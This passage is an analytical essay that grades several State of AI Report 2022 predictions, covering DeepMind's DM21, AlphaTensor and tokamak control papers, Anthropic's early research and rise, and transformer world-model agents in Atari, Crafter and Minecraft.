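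The second paper, published in Science the same month, was about chemistry. Density functional theory lets chemists calculate a molecule's energy from its electron density (how thickly the electrons are spread at each point). This is far easier than tracking every electron separately. One term in the energy formula has no known exact form, so chemists approximate it. Many approximations fail when a molecule is pulled apart, because they wrongly leave a fraction of an electron on each piece. DeepMind trained a network called DM21 to approximate the missing term. The training data included imaginary atoms with fractional numbers of electrons, for which theory gives the right answer.

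In August 2022 Science published a comment by Gerasimov and colleagues, who argued that DeepMind had not shown that DM21 could handle such cases outside its training data, partly because about half of a key benchmark overlapped with that data. DeepMind replied that the objections were wrong or irrelevant to its main conclusions. Hogarth and Benaich mentioned neither the comment nor the reply in their report, although they warned on another slide about test data leaking into training data. In 2024 Zhao, Gould and Vuckovic tried DM21 on molecules containing transition metals. The calculations often failed to settle on an answer, but when they did, DM21 was about as accurate as a standard method.

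The third paper, on AlphaTensor, came out six days before the scorecard. AlphaTensor searches for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer individual multiplications. The school method needs 8 multiplications for two 2×2 matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 7. Applying his method twice reduces the number for two 4×4 matrices from 64 to 49.

DeepMind turned the search into a single-player game. A three-dimensional array of numbers, T, represents the multiplication problem, and the aim is to write it as a sum of simple pieces:

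T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R

Each move subtracts one piece, which corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. R is the number of moves, so a shorter game means a faster algorithm. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, it improved on the record for some other sizes, including a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 one, which went from 80 multiplications to 76.

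Hogarth and Benaich exaggerated when they wrote that this work boosts "essentially everything happening on our phones". DeepMind reported speedups of 10–20% for large matrices on particular chips. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat its record for 5×5 matrices in the same 0-and-1 arithmetic.

DM21, a useful but disputed advance, is the only one of the three papers in the physical sciences. AlphaTensor is computer science, and the third paper is mathematics, which is not usually considered a physical science.

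The slide after the three papers had a much better candidate. In February 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne published a system for controlling the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped experimental fusion reactor. Magnetic coils keep the extremely hot gas away from the walls, and they have to be adjusted thousands of times a second. A neural network learned to do this by trial and error in a simulator and then controlled the coils on the real machine. It could also hold the plasma in new shapes, including one planned for ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France.

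This work was in plasma physics, fell within the prediction window and succeeded on real equipment. The "Yes" is reasonable, though whether the advance was "major" is a matter of opinion, because it did not by itself bring fusion power much closer. The scorecard never mentioned it. A later web summary of the edition, *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), lists plasma control as a scientific highlight and omits all three papers on which the grade was based.

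### Anthropic as a third pole of AGI research

The prediction set a very high standard. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. OpenAI's Dota system beat the reigning world champions in 2019, after the equivalent of thousands of years of practice. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples. People well outside AI research noticed all three.

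Anthropic had the right people for something similar, and it had raised $124 million. According to Hogarth and Benaich, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pioneered OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Tom Brown had built the infrastructure for training models of that size. But Anthropic described itself as an "AI safety and research company", and by their count 42% of its staff worked on alignment, the highest share of any organization they looked at. So it was less likely than OpenAI or DeepMind to want a spectacular demonstration.

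Its main publications in the prediction window were about understanding language models and making them safer:

- *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022) studied a mechanism inside transformers that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely the next time A appears. These heads form quite suddenly during training, just as the model gets better at learning from examples in its prompt.
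- *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (April 2022) used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant trains to score well with that model.
- *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (July 2022) found that large models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct.
- *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (August 2022) had people try to provoke harmful answers. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got bigger.
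- *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022) showed how a small network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, which helps to explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret.

The work on induction heads and superposition became very influential in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The grade of "No" was still correct, because none of these papers showed an AI system doing something that had seemed out of reach, as AlphaGo and GPT-3 had. Anthropic's assistant paper also came a few months after OpenAI released InstructGPT, a set of models trained with human feedback.

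Anthropic may have had a model that would have changed the result. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also said that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. This is Anthropic's own, flattering account, but the timing is plausible because the April 2022 paper already described a working assistant with up to 52 billion parameters.

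The prediction begins "Anthropic publishes", so an unreleased model cannot count. The account does show, though, that the prediction was flawed because it measured Anthropic's importance by the kind of publication the company was trying to avoid. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks after the grading, and Anthropic did not offer Claude to the public until the following March.

Hogarth's investment in Anthropic matters more for the prediction than for the grade, because he was telling readers that a company he partly owned would soon rank with DeepMind and OpenAI. Hogarth and Benaich disclosed the stake three slides after the predictions, but not on the prediction slide or on the two earlier slides that introduced Anthropic as a "potential third pole". A note in either place would have been better. When the British government put Hogarth in charge of its AI taskforce in June 2023, it announced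 that he had agreed to sell his holdings in companies building AI models like Anthropic's.

Anthropic did become a third pole, but later than predicted and in a different way, mainly by selling good models. In March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, and by late 2026 its models were among the strongest in the world, alongside OpenAI's and Google's.

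### Agents that learn in transformer world models

Hogarth and Benaich predicted that transformers would replace recurrent networks as world models, and that agents using them would beat people in "large and rich game environments". The agents would be trained by reinforcement learning, in which they learn from rewards by trial and error.

An agent that learns in a world model repeats three steps. It plays the real game for a while and records the screens, its actions and the rewards. The world model then trains on these recordings until it can predict the result of each action. Finally, the agent practises inside the world model, where it can play millions of rounds without using the real game. A weakness of this method is that the agent can only learn about things the world model has already learned.

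IRIS, the main evidence for the "Yes", is a clear example. Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, used one network to compress each screen into a short string of symbols, or tokens. A transformer similar to GPT then predicted the next screen's tokens from all the screens and actions in its memory:

ẑₜ₊₁ ~ p(ẑₜ₊₁ | z₀, a₀, …, zₜ, aₜ)

In this formula, z stands for the tokens of a screen and a stands for an action. The transformer also predicted the reward and whether the game was over. The agent learned only from these predictions, and its play in the real game served to improve the world model.

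IRIS beat the human score in 10 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of real play in each. Its average score was 1.046, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. A few games pull that average up, including Boxing, where IRIS scored 70 points to the human's 12, which accounts for about a fifth of the total across all 26 games. The median was below 0.3, so in a typical game IRIS was much closer to random play than to a person. In Seaquest, for example, it scored 661 points to the human's 42,055.

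Micheli and colleagues traced some of the failures to rare events. To leave the first level of Frostbite, the player has to build an igloo and then go back to it from the bottom of the screen. The agent almost never managed this by chance, so the world model had too few examples of the later levels for the agent to practise them. This is a serious problem for the prediction, because large, rich games contain many things that a beginner rarely reaches.

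Atari games are neither large nor rich. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) points out that the games are nearly deterministic, so an agent can memorize a sequence of moves, and that each game tests only one or two skills.

A recurrent world model had also passed human level on Atari before the prediction was made. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, whose median score across 55 games was above that of a human gamer. Hogarth and Benaich gave it a slide in their 2021 report. IRIS was an advance in efficiency, since DreamerV2 needed about 500 times as much play. But the prediction was about beating people, and DreamerV2 still did better on that measure.

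The other evidence was Gato, a DeepMind transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained it to imitate recordings of other agents, and it matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. The scorecard noted that Gato did not use reinforcement learning, but described it as a transformer that "predicts the next state and action". That description is wrong about states in games. Reed and colleagues state that Gato does not predict images or other non-text observations, so it has no world model of the games it plays.

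Elsewhere in the 2022 report, Hogarth and Benaich wrote that Gato "partially proves" the prediction. Even that was generous to Gato, but it would have described IRIS well, since IRIS had the right design and beat people in some small games. The grade should have been "Sort of". The State of AI Report still lists the prediction as a hit, on the grounds that the two systems "make progress in this direction".

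Recurrent networks remained in use. DreamerV3, the next agent in the series, also used one, and according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. Minecraft is large and rich, with practically endless worlds, and getting a diamond takes a long chain of steps, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe.

Transformers caught up in 2025, first in a smaller game. Crafter is a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and a new map for each game. Dedieu and colleagues built a transformer-based agent that earned 67.4% of the possible reward in Craftax-classic, a near-copy of Crafter, after a million steps. Human experts earned 65.0% and DreamerV3 earned 53.2%.

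The agent had practised in the real game as well as in its world model. When it learned only from the world model, its score dropped to 55.0%, slightly below the 55.5% of the researchers' agent with no world model. The agent was also less versatile than people. On Crafter's second score, which gives more credit for managing every achievement at least occasionally, it got 27.9%, while experts had scored about 50% in the original game. A few months later, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reported that another transformer agent, EMERALD, had passed human experts in Crafter itself, with a budget of ten million steps.

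The Dreamer series switched to a transformer that September. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and it did not play the real Minecraft until it was tested. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced players take 20 minutes on average to find one.

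| Agent | World model | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 (2020) | Recurrent | Atari | Above human level across 55 games |
| Gato (2022) | None | Atari | Human level or better in 23 games |
| IRIS (2022) | Transformer | Atari | Better than people in 10 of 26 games |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Recurrent | Minecraft | First to find diamonds from scratch |
| Dedieu and colleagues' agent (2025) | Transformer | Craftax-classic | Slightly above experts in reward |
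| EMERALD (2025) | Transformer | Crafter | Above experts |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Transformer | Minecraft | Far below experienced players |

If Crafter counts as large and rich, the prediction came true in 2025, more than two years late. If the standard is a game like Minecraft, Dreamer 4 had the right kind of world model but performed far below human level.
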